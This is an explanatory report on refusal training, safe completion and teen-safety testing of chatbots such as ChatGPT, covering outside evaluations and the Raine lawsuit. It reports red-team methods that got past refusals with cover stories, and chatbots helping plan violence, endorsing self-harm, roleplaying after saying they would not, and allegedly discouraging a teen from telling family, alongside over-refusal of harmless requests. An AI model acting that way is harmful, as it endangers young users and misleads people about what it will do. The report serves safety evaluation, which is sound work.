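# Why refusal training alone cannot guarantee that chatbots are safe for teenagers

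## What does refusal training do, and what would a guarantee require?

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. In refusal training, the company that builds the model teaches it to decline requests the company judges harmful, first by showing it example replies and then by rating the replies it writes itself. Companies also train models to make crisis referrals, which means naming a hotline, a professional or another source of medical help when someone seems to be at risk. ChatGPT's models have had this sort of training since early 2023, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

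Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children that the polling firm SSRS ran in March 2026 for the children's-media nonprofit, puts the share at 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds, rising to 71% at ages 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. An independent poll by the Pew Research Center in late 2025, which Briefly's *Two-thirds of US teens use AI chatbots, says Pew* relays, found 64% of 13- to 17-year-olds using chatbots and 28% doing so at least once a day. Some 59% had used ChatGPT. (The two polls asked different questions of different age groups, so the gap between them says little about growth.)

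More than half of American teenagers use chatbots for schoolwork, according to another Pew survey reported in The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Children also use AI for personal matters. Among the AI users in the Common Sense Media census, 57% had asked it about their health or body (75% at ages 16 and 17), and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. This group includes children who only read AI summaries in search results. Of all the children in the census, 12% would go to a chatbot before an adult with a question about their health or body, as would 27% of the daily AI users.

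### How a model learns to refuse

Take a harmless request. A 15-year-old is writing a school report on crime prevention and asks a chatbot how thieves steal parked cars.

In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. At this stage it has not yet been trained to refuse requests. It would continue the student's question as some document might, with a newspaper article, an argument on a forum, more questions of the same type, or a working set of instructions, all of which appear in its training text. Nothing in pretraining marks one of these as the right response to send to a child.

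Next, trainers pair example requests with the replies they want and adjust the weights to make such replies more likely. For an openly criminal request, the example reply apologizes and refuses. The car question is harder to classify. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older policy on wrongdoing, which required a model to refuse outright if a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did. A model following that policy could well have refused our student.

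The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to the same request, a grader scores each one, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. People can do the grading, but for OpenAI's recent models, other models do much of it, scoring replies against a written policy.

OpenAI also uses written policy earlier in the process, through a method it calls deliberative alignment. Trainers give a model the policy and tell it to consult the text before answering. They discard the unsafe answers, delete the policy from the request, and train the model on the remaining requests, reasoning, and answers. When the student's question arrives, the model can then reason about the policy without being shown the text. This helps, but OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* opens by admitting that extensively trained models still comply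 with some malicious requests and refuse some harmless ones.

### Refusal and safe completion

Refusal training teaches a model to decide from a request's wording whether to answer or refuse. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that this can fail badly. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two requests for the same hazardous technical details. The model refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full.

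Their alternative is safe completion, a reply that gives whatever help is safe and leaves out the dangerous part. The example replies now show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers something else. The larger change is in the scoring. One grader gives each reply a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, another gives it a helpfulness score *h* on the same scale, and the reward is the product:

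*r = h × s*

Some invented numbers show what this does to the car question. A curt refusal is perfectly safe and nearly useless, so *s* = 1, *h* = 0.1 and the reward is 0.1. A step-by-step guide to stealing a car is just what a thief would want, but *s* = 0 wipes out the reward however helpful the guide is. A general account of how thefts happen and how owners prevent them might score *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.8, for a reward of 0.8. Training therefore pulls the model towards the general account, which happens to be what the student needed. (OpenAI's revised policy treats this very topic that way: broad overviews of car thieves' methods are allowed.)

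The measured gains from safe-completion training are larger for helpfulness than for safety. Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, as safe, against 85% for o3. They found the GPT-5 reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and the o3 reply more helpful in 32%. Those two models also differ in many ways besides safety training. When two models differed only in safety training, reviewers rated 90% of replies as safe with safe-completion training and 87% without it. In both comparisons, they rated about one in ten replies from the safe-completion model as unsafe. The test covered only requests about illicit behaviour, so it does not directly measure how the same models answer a teenager who talks about self-harm.

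### A tendency, and the software around it

Every step so far changes the network's weights without installing a rule. When a message comes in, the network uses its context (everything available to it at that moment, including the earlier conversation) to compute probabilities for the next piece of text. The software picks one of the likely pieces, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. For certain contexts, the reply is usually a refusal. No line of code in this process compares the request with a list of forbidden topics and stops the reply.

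A different context can therefore produce a different reply to the same words. Each turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply) adds to the context, and OpenAI acknowledges that its safety training can weaken as a conversation grows long.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first released as a draft in 2024, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why its models fall short. Training lags behind new rules and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. The most relevant reason here is that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors."

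The Spec contains what OpenAI calls hard rules, meaning that no user or developer has the authority to override them. The model still has to learn to follow them through the same training as everything else.

Software around the model can enforce a fixed rule, which refusal training cannot. ChatGPT includes classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "self-harm risk" or "no risk", and the software blocks any reply that a classifier marks as a violation. But the classifier's decision is itself a learned estimate, and OpenAI has traced cases of missed content to classifiers that underrated its severity.

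### When minors got their own rules

For most of ChatGPT's history, OpenAI wanted it to behave the same way with a 14-year-old as with a 40-year-old. "Historically, we specified a single ideal model behavior for all of our users," OpenAI wrote on 26 August 2025, adding that it had begun to introduce extra protections when it knew a user was under 18.

OpenAI then moved quickly to treat teenagers separately. In September 2025, HealthDay's *OpenAI launches teen safe ChatGPT with parental controls* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to direct under-18s to a version of ChatGPT with its own content rules. By October, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a more protected version that reduced graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI released a Teen Safety Blueprint on 6 November. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint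 for teen AI safety standards* (2025) notes that the company hoped lawmakers would draw on it, at a time when senators were proposing to ban chatbots for minors.

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added its first Model Spec section for users aged 13 to 17, the Under-18 Principles. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect. The model should take extra care when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm, eating disorders and body image, drugs and risky stunts, explicit material, or romantic and sexual roleplay, and when a teenager asks it to help hide unsafe behaviour. If danger is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services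 or a crisis line. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI accurately calls this "intended model behavior", since the principles describe how the model should act but don't guarantee that it will.

OpenAI tightened the principles on 18 August 2026, when it launched a teenage mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the new text says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test report from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes the mode as a bundle of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate model. ChatGPT switches these on for accounts it classifies as belonging to teenagers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released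 on 3 September, reports new under-18 training of the model itself, in the stage after pretraining. The same weights now produce both adult and teenage behaviour, and the model must receive information about the user's age before it can apply the teenage behaviour.

### Three standards of safety

Whether refusal training makes a chatbot safe depends on what "safe" means. People use the word for at least three different standards, and evidence that a chatbot meets one can be nearly worthless for showing that it meets another.

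The least demanding standard is a good average score. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave several OpenAI models 596 short test conversations, using everyday prompts with no tricks, and had another model grade the replies for compliance with the Model Spec. Scores ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Such a test is good for ranking models, but Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because they did not weight the prompts by importance or frequency. One prompt checks whether a model told to write a single haiku writes only one, and failing it lowers a plain average as much as giving a bad answer to a suicidal child.

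A stricter standard is a low failure rate on hard cases. OpenAI published its first dedicated under-18 tests in August 2026, in a system card for an update to GPT-5.6, and repeated them for Astra. The tests use some of the most difficult examples from real use and cover six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six, which is good evidence of improvement where it matters most. As OpenAI points out, the results don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI also ran the tests with under-18 protections switched on, so they show how the model behaves once the user has been identified as a teenager.

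Measuring how often failures occur requires data from live traffic. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI distinguishes online measurements, which show how common a risk is among actual users, from offline tests, which probe conversations close to the worst case. A company that wants to claim a low failure rate needs both.

Even a very low failure rate adds up over many conversations. Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of a thousand, independently each time. A teenager who has a thousand conversations with it, about three a day for a year, then has a 63% chance of meeting at least one failure. OpenAI accounts for this in its toughest tests of deliberate attacks on Astra, where the model succeeds only if it stays safe across all *n* attempts. A model that is safe 99% of the time on each independent attempt would stay safe through a hundred attempts only 37% of the time. The Common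 Sense Media census also counts by person, and 17% of the children in it who used chatbots said that a chatbot had at some point shown or told them something not OK or not meant for their age. This measure is loose because it relies on each child's judgement and covers every brand of chatbot, but it is closer to what a parent wants to know than a per-reply score.

The third standard is a guarantee that every user will get a safe reply in every conversation. No number of successful tests can prove this, though a single failure would disprove it. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Three thousand test conversations without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million conversations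 without a failure, sampled to resemble real use, and the next version of the model would need another three million. OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. If each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand failures every week. OpenAI writes of its own tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

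So testing could not provide a guarantee. That would take a proof covering every context the model might read, or software that does not depend on what the model writes. Such software can guarantee narrow things, such as that a closed account gets no replies or that a hotline number appears under every message. Guaranteeing that each reply will be safe for the teenager reading it would also require an agreed definition of a safe reply and reliable knowledge of who is typing. OpenAI concedes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". If a 13-year-old has signed up as an adult and nothing corrects the mistake, a model that perfectly followed its rules for adults and for teenagers would still apply the adult rules.

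## How reliably do chatbots refuse when the user is a teenager?

Outside researchers have mostly tried to measure how often chatbots fail on hard cases. They write messages that a troubled or reckless teenager might send, give them to a chatbot and judge the replies. Nobody can ethically run such a test on real teenagers in danger, so researchers usually use an adult with an invented profile or, in some academic benchmarks, another language model. Most of these tests use single questions or exchanges of a few turns, and refusal training ought to work best in conversations that short.

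### ChatGPT in the summer of 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter rules on online platforms, ran an early large test for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). Researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-old personas: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on her weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They spent up to two hours on each persona's script of 20 prompts, and also took up ChatGPT's own suggestions when these looked likely to lead to harmful content. If ChatGPT refused, they tried again with a simple cover story, which was often enough to get an answer. Two of the personas got harmful advice within two minutes of signing up, and the girl fixated on her weight got it within twenty.

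The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. It reported, in an article PBS carried, that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave a detailed, personalized plan for it.

The figure that made headlines, 53% harmful replies, comes from a separate experiment. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times to GPT-4o, the model behind the three accounts, through its API (the interface that software developers use). They labelled the 1,200 replies by hand, with a second person checking the labels and a third settling disagreements. They counted 638 replies as harmful.

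The group's own breakdown suggests that the 1,200 replies behave more like a sample of 60, the number of prompts. Only 36 of the prompts ever drew a harmful reply through the API, and 638 of the 720 replies to those prompts (89%) were harmful. None of the 480 replies to the other 24 prompts were harmful. GPT-4o was therefore fairly consistent for any given wording, but it treated only some wordings as dangerous. A different list of prompts could easily have produced an overall harmful-reply rate of 20% or 80%.

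The list also mixed outright requests for dangerous help with factual questions of a kind that a health website might answer. The label "harmful" covered any answer that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. The API requests did not come from the teenage accounts, so GPT-4o had little sign that a child was asking, apart from mentions of school, parents and (once) an age. That may not have mattered much in 2025, because OpenAI still wanted the same behaviour for users of every age.

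In the chat window, 45 of the 60 prompts drew a harmful reply, against 36 through the API, even though the API had 20 chances to fail on each prompt. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), in a technical brief on auditing chatbots, calls the API a vendor's thinnest deployment. The chat window should be safer because it can add filters and other protections. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suspects that hidden instructions in the chat product made the model more compliant. The gap could also have arisen because each prompt in the chat window came with the earlier conversation in context, or because the researchers pressed on after refusals there.

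OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who express harmful thoughts to talk to a professional or a loved one, and that it was working on better detection of distress (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*). GPT-4o is now an old model, and the 53% figure doesn't apply to current ones. But the test showed that a chatbot would give dangerous help to a self-declared 13-year-old who asked in plain language, even after more than two years of refusal training.

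### Ten chatbots and a boy who hints at violence

In November and December 2025, the same group worked with CNN to test ten chatbots, and published the results the following March. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings and assassinations. Gizmodo describes four prompts per scenario, with two suggesting that the user was thinking about violence, followed by two asking for practical help. The test produced 720 replies, 72 from each chatbot.

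On average the chatbots assisted in 75% of replies and discouraged the user in 12%, but results varied widely. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Eight of the ten chatbots, all but Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude, helped in more than half of their replies. Claude actively discouraged the user in 76% of replies and often added a crisis helpline. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026) reports the finding that Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, sometimes encouraged the violence.

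This design is harder for a model to handle than a single blunt request. In one of the failures eWeek lists, ChatGPT supplied maps of high-school campuses. A new student might want the same map, so the request alone reveals little about intent. To recognize the danger, the chatbot has to connect the request to what the boy wrote two messages earlier. A model that has learned to decide from the wording of the latest request will tend to supply the map.

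Claude's score shows that the requests were not too ambiguous for the technology of 2025. My AI refused most of the requests while ChatGPT helped with most of them, even though Gizmodo calls My AI a wrapper around ChatGPT. The two products may have been running different versions of the model, but the result fits the idea that the instructions and filters a company puts around a model can matter as much as its training.

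The percentages for single products deserve some caution. With 72 replies, a figure such as 76% has a margin of error of at least ten points either way, and probably more because replies within a scenario resemble each other. The group, a campaigning organisation, also wrote the scenarios to find failures and decided what counted as assistance. The scenarios don't measure how many 13-year-olds ask such things.

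### What clinical researchers found

The tests in medical journals are smaller, and their scenarios come from people who treat adolescents or train those who do. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (JAMA Network Open, October 2025), the pediatrician Ryan Brewster and his colleagues tested the 25 most-visited consumer chatbots, excluding pornographic services and products built specifically for mental health. They held 75 conversations, playing teenagers from three cases used to train health workers (self-harm, sexual assault and a substance use disorder).

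The sample included general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and companion chatbots, which play a particular person or character. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that the companions did worse on all five of the study's measures, including whether the reply was appropriate and whether the chatbot recognised that a human professional should take over. One chatbot responded indifferently to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts and told the user to go ahead. The general assistants did better but still failed to point to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers tried each of the three cases only once on each of the 25 chatbots, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot fails regularly or failed that time by chance. They also did not give the same cases to human clinicians, and Brewster himself cautions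 against generalising about quality.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), a pilot study in JMIR Mental Health, tested whether ten chatbots would oppose a teenager's bad plans, which is close to testing refusal. Eight of the chatbots acted as therapists and two were sold as companions. Three fictional teenagers put six highly problematic proposals to each chatbot, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. The therapist bots endorsed an average of 1.5 of the six and the companions 3.5. Overall, the bots endorsed the proposal in 19 of 60 cases, a little under a third, and none opposed all six.

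The misses were uneven in a telling way. All ten bots reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But when a depressed girl referred to dying in veiled terms, three of them failed to see what she meant and supported her. The 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a similar split in the wider literature. Newer chatbots have become much better at responding to direct statements in simulated youth conversations, while other tests still find serious gaps in detecting risk. (The review also gives a separate figure for the self-harm persona in the 2025 ChatGPT test: 44% of replies were harmful, somewhat below the overall 53%.)

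Researchers have paid less attention to eating disorders. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* tested two chatbots with questions about eating, weight and appearance. When a persona kept asking how to lose weight fast, the chatbots sympathised with the wish and then explained why it was a bad idea at that age, which is roughly what a safe completion should do. However, the replies were formulaic, and the chatbots did not ask about the teenager's situation, so they gave much the same advice whether or not she was already ill.

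### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after its launch

The tests described so far all predate the teenage mode that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment tested that mode, so the assessment is the best outside evidence on how a current chatbot responds to an account identified as a teenager's.

The Institute had already run a full set of teenage prompts on ChatGPT between 13 July and 17 August. It ran them again between 25 August and 28 September, after confirming that its accounts were in the new mode. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total, split about evenly. Most accounts had self-declared ages from 13 to 17, and ChatGPT never asked testers to prove their age. The testers left the default settings on. The prompts included 390 on mental health and 168 on development, which covered friendship, crushes and a teenager's relationship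 with the chatbot. At least three experts, from a panel that included practising child psychiatrists, reviewed the replies to each mental-health prompt.

ChatGPT did well on refusal. In the testing, it did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it generally did not provide methods or coach users in concealment. In one sequence on a 13-year-old's account, it declined to set a minimum calorie figure, refused to help hide a habit from the girl's mother, and identified the physical symptoms that meant she was in danger. It then told her more than once to tell her mother and see a pediatrician. ChatGPT also refused every prompt for explicit romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch.

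These are much the same subjects on which GPT-4o failed in 2025, and the result is close to the opposite. The two tests used different prompts and graders, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But a change this large on plain dangerous requests is hard to explain by the choice of prompts, and it is strong evidence that refusal training can work. The classifiers and instructions that ChatGPT adds around the model may account for some of the improvement, since the Institute tested the whole product and could not separate their effects.

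The results for violent roleplay were worse. When testers asked ChatGPT to act out a scene with a gun, it said it would not, then began narrating the scene in the first person in the next sentence. It did something similar with a shooting at a carnival, promising to keep the violence non-graphic and then playing a father protecting his daughter. OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit first-person violent roleplay even when it is non-graphic, and the testers could get past this limit as easily after the launch as before. The scenes were fairly mild, but they show that a stated refusal does not reliably stop the model from complying, even within the same reply.

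ChatGPT's limit on romance also failed when the wording changed. It turned down open declarations of desire, but when a tester asked a question that assumed the two were a couple, as a jealous girlfriend might, it answered as a partner.

The Institute found that ChatGPT generally refused to give children self-harm instructions, but still gave it the worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", for everyone under 18. Most of the reasons did not involve refusal: missed crisis referrals, alerts that did not reach parents, and test accounts registered to adults, which stayed in the adult experience even after the testers said they were 13. The rating alone could therefore mislead a reader about how well ChatGPT refuses such requests.

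The assessment has limits. The two rounds ran one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could explain any difference between them. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, with new under-18 training, nine days into the second round. The Institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers left out voice mode, image generation and group chats.

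Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* discloses that the Institute takes funding from philanthropy and from industry, including the makers of some of the products it rates. The Institute says it keeps full editorial control. OpenAI saw a draft of this assessment and could propose factual corrections. A funder's influence would normally make a rating more lenient, but this rating was as severe as the scale allows, so undue leniency seems unlikely here. An organisation calling for teenagers to stay off ChatGPT would also have least reason to exaggerate the favourable findings on refusal.

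These results fall short of a guarantee. Even if all of the roughly 2,000 prompts in the second round had been dangerous requests and ChatGPT had handled every one safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 670, by the 3/*n* rule of thumb. Most of the prompts were not dangerous requests, so the actual upper limit is higher.

### Younger children

Most safety training and testing is designed with adult users in mind. Children write differently, trust more and may not notice when an answer is unsuitable for them, so safeguards tuned on adults' messages could miss the danger in a child's. Several academic groups have built benchmarks to test this. The clearest results concern children too young to hold a ChatGPT account, and they don't necessarily apply to teenagers.

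*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChildSafe, a benchmark in which a language model plays a child aged 6–8, 9–11, 12–14 or 15–17. The younger the simulated child, the more random the model's output, the shorter its messages and the smaller its vocabulary. The model is also instructed to type like a child and to trust everything the chatbot writes. Each simulated child held five-turn conversations with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-4o then scored the chatbots' replies from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including privacy, emotional safety and resistance to manipulation.

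GPT-5 had the highest overall score, at 0.777, and DeepSeek the lowest, at about 0.70. The four chatbots averaged 0.715 with the 6- to 8-year-olds and 0.797 with the 9- to 11-year-olds. Murali and colleagues call this a fall of up to 11.5%, though measured from the higher score it is 10.3%. The gap is between two groups of children, both below ChatGPT's minimum age. ChildSafe has no adult group, although the abstract compares the figure with "standard baselines", which sounds like a comparison with adults.

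ChildSafe offers little evidence about teenagers. Gemini scored best with the 15- to 17-year-olds. But the scoring weights change with age, with emotional safety falling from a quarter of the score at ages 6–8 to a twentieth at 15–17, so scores are not quite comparable across age groups. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 1,200 multi-turn interactions in one place and 1,200 turns in another, and elsewhere counts 300 distinct conversations.

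In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, a benchmark from May 2026, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea tested how chatbots' replies change when the model learns that a child is asking. They wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models in three ways: with no sign of who was asking, with wording that suggested a child, and with an instruction giving the age range. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited a child. The average score rose by 0.89 points when the wording suggested a child, and by another 0.78 when the instruction gave the age range. The best model scored 4.98 when given the age range.

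The low scores without any hint are unsurprising, because the grader judged replies by a child's needs when the model had no reason to think the user was a child. The size of the improvement with a hint shows that these models could already write suitably for a 9-year-old and mostly needed to be told they were talking to one. Arif and colleagues also translated the questions into three other languages. Replies in Urdu scored significantly lower than those in English, and some of the smaller models dropped the most. Almost every other test in this area is in English, so the good refusal results may not hold for teenagers who write in other languages.

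### Benchmarks for teenagers

*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 prompts written for ages 7 to 12 and another 100 for ages 13 to 17. In the teenage set, 30 prompts concern a mental-health crisis or over-reliance on the chatbot, 15 treat the chatbot as a person, 14 are sexual and 11 are about self-harm. Human reviewers judged each reply safe or harmful and rated it on a six-step scale from a firm refusal with an explanation, through evasion and partial compliance, to active encouragement.

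Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave safe replies 95% of the time and GPT-4o 94.5%. Two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, gave safe replies 74.2% and 71.5% of the time. Anyone can download and run models like these, so a teenager using an obscure app may be talking to a model much less well trained than ChatGPT. These percentages are averages across both age bands, so they don't show how the models treat teenagers specifically.

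GPT-4o scored 94.5% in the test by Jiao and colleagues, but in a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the same family of model gave harmless replies only 47% of the time. Both groups used human judges and had children in mind. But Jiao and colleagues adapted some of their prompts from published collections of attacks on chatbots for adults, which developers know about and may have trained against. They also counted a reply as harmful mainly when it fulfilled a harmful request or refused it inadequately, whereas the Center counted anything that could lead to unsafe behaviour. Even when testers are honest, choices like these can make one model look nearly safe or mostly dangerous, so a refusal rate means little without the list of prompts used to measure it.

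The November 2026 benchmark in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) is the most relevant to teenagers, because each of the 118 requests it gave to six models included a line stating that the user was a teen. In 43 of the requests, the subject itself signalled a risk, such as alcohol, vaping or sex. The other 75 were ordinary requests for films or television series, where the right response is to recommend something suitable for their age.

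All six models gave unsuitable replies more often to ordinary requests than to requests on risky subjects. Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, gave none on the risky subjects but replied unsuitably to 80% of the film and television requests, often by recommending titles rated for adults. The gap was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap, about 15 points, partly because a comparatively high 18.6% of its replies on the risky subjects were unsuitable.

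The researchers then took the 75 ordinary requests and replaced a harmless adjective with "explicit" or "naughty". For five of the six models, the share of unsuitable replies fell by between 15 and 57 points, mostly because the models began to refuse, although the user was a teenager in both versions. These models seem to have learned to be careful around certain words, but much less about how to be careful with a teenager. The sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave far more unsuitable replies, as if it took the adjective as an instruction.

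One objection to this reading, which Misra and colleagues partly concede, is that a request for an explicit film is a different request, so a model should respond differently. That is fair, and it explains why refusals went up, but it doesn't explain why a model recommended adult titles to a user identified as a teenager in the first place.

Misra and colleagues also used activation patching on two of the open models. This copies a network's internal values from its run on one version of a prompt into its run on another to see which values change the reply. Swapping the values at the altered word changed the reply only when done in the early layers, which they take as a sign of sensitivity to individual words. This evidence is weaker than the behavioural result because information about a word tends to spread to other positions as it passes through the network. Patching one position would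 therefore probably lose its effect in later layers whatever the model was doing with the word.

The stakes are lower here than with self-harm, because an R-rated film will not injure a 16-year-old. The models were also mostly small, cheap ones. But the finding is consistent with the gap that the Youth AI Safety Institute found in how ChatGPT handles romance. The Institute also found no difference in language, complexity or choice of topic between ChatGPT's treatment of accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to behave differently with teenagers, but apparently not to distinguish between younger and older ones.

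### What a simulated teenager leaves out

Tests with simulated users can show that a failure is possible and, if done carefully, repeatable, but real teenagers say things that no researcher has thought to script. In ChildSafe, Murali and colleagues checked that their simulated children matched real speech on measures such as sentence length and variety of words, and that experts could tell the age groups apart. Yet in one published sample, the simulated 15- to 17-year-old uses teenage spelling but otherwise sounds like a chatbot. It responds to a request for help with fractions by saying it is happy to assist, then asks whether climate change or the ethics of AI wouldn't be a more pressing topic. Murali and colleagues claim only that their agents are plausible. They argue that failing even with these agents shows a model is unsafe for children, while passing is much weaker evidence that it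 is safe.

Adult testers are imperfect substitutes for teenagers. They understand what they are asking for and how refusals work, and they often keep pushing because their job is to find failures. Some teenagers push just as hard, but others may close the app after one refusal or look for the answer somewhere worse. Scripted tests can't show how a teenager will react to a refusal, so even a perfect refusal rate wouldn't establish that the refusals kept anyone safe.

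These tests also don't measure how often teenagers get harmful replies in ordinary use, or how those replies affect them. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies how people interact with AI, posed the open question to Science News: "is the average teenager at risk or are these upsetting examples extreme exceptions?" The companies have the conversations that would help answer it, but they mostly don't know what the teenagers did afterwards.

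## What happens to safeguards in long conversations?

Some teenagers talk to a chatbot for hours a day over many months, and a test that ends after four messages can't show how the chatbot will respond to them. The best-known case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

### The Raine case

In their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents describe a slow change in how their son used ChatGPT. He started in September 2024 with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and soon asked about universities, careers and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he began writing about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. By the parents' account, ChatGPT responded with sympathy and further questions but did not point him to anyone else.

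He was using GPT-4o through a paid account. In December, he mentioned suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT treated the thought as common and understandable, and that over the following months it gave him information about methods, sometimes adding crisis resources. They also allege that it discouraged him from letting his family see how much danger he was in.

The family amended the complaint in October 2025 and added figures on his use of ChatGPT. According to *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's lawyers, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, 200 a day in March and 300 a day in April. The share of chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April, which means an increase from one such chat every day or two to about fifty a day.

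The original complaint, as reported by Tech Policy Press, also says that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The 1,275 figure proves little by itself, because it doesn't separate crisis referrals from harmful replies. The figures are also hard to reconcile. At April's alleged rate, the last eleven days would contain about 560 chats with self-harm language, well above the 377 messages that the software flagged in total. Either the lawyers counted more broadly than the software did, or the software missed many messages.

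OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, filed on 25 November, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the parents quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

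The two accounts of the referrals can both be true. A hundred referrals spread over thousands of chats would still be a small share of ChatGPT's replies, and the parents themselves allege that it sometimes attached crisis resources to harmful information. The referrals suggest that this part of the training worked at least some of the time, but we can't learn from them what ChatGPT wrote in between. Whether a safeguard failed is also a separate question from whether that failure caused a death.

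The parents do not claim that good safeguards wore out. They call the death the predictable result of design choices, and their lawyers point to changes in OpenAI's written rules. By the lawyers' account, OpenAI's guidelines told the model to refuse conversations about self-harm until May 2024, then told it not to change the subject or quit, and in February 2025 softened the wording against encouraging self-harm. If the lawyers are right, some of the alleged replies were close to what OpenAI had asked for, and the length of the conversations would explain less than it seems to. OpenAI's position is that it had already trained its models not to give self-harm instructions. (Staying in the conversation is not reckless in itself, since a flat refusal can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to.)

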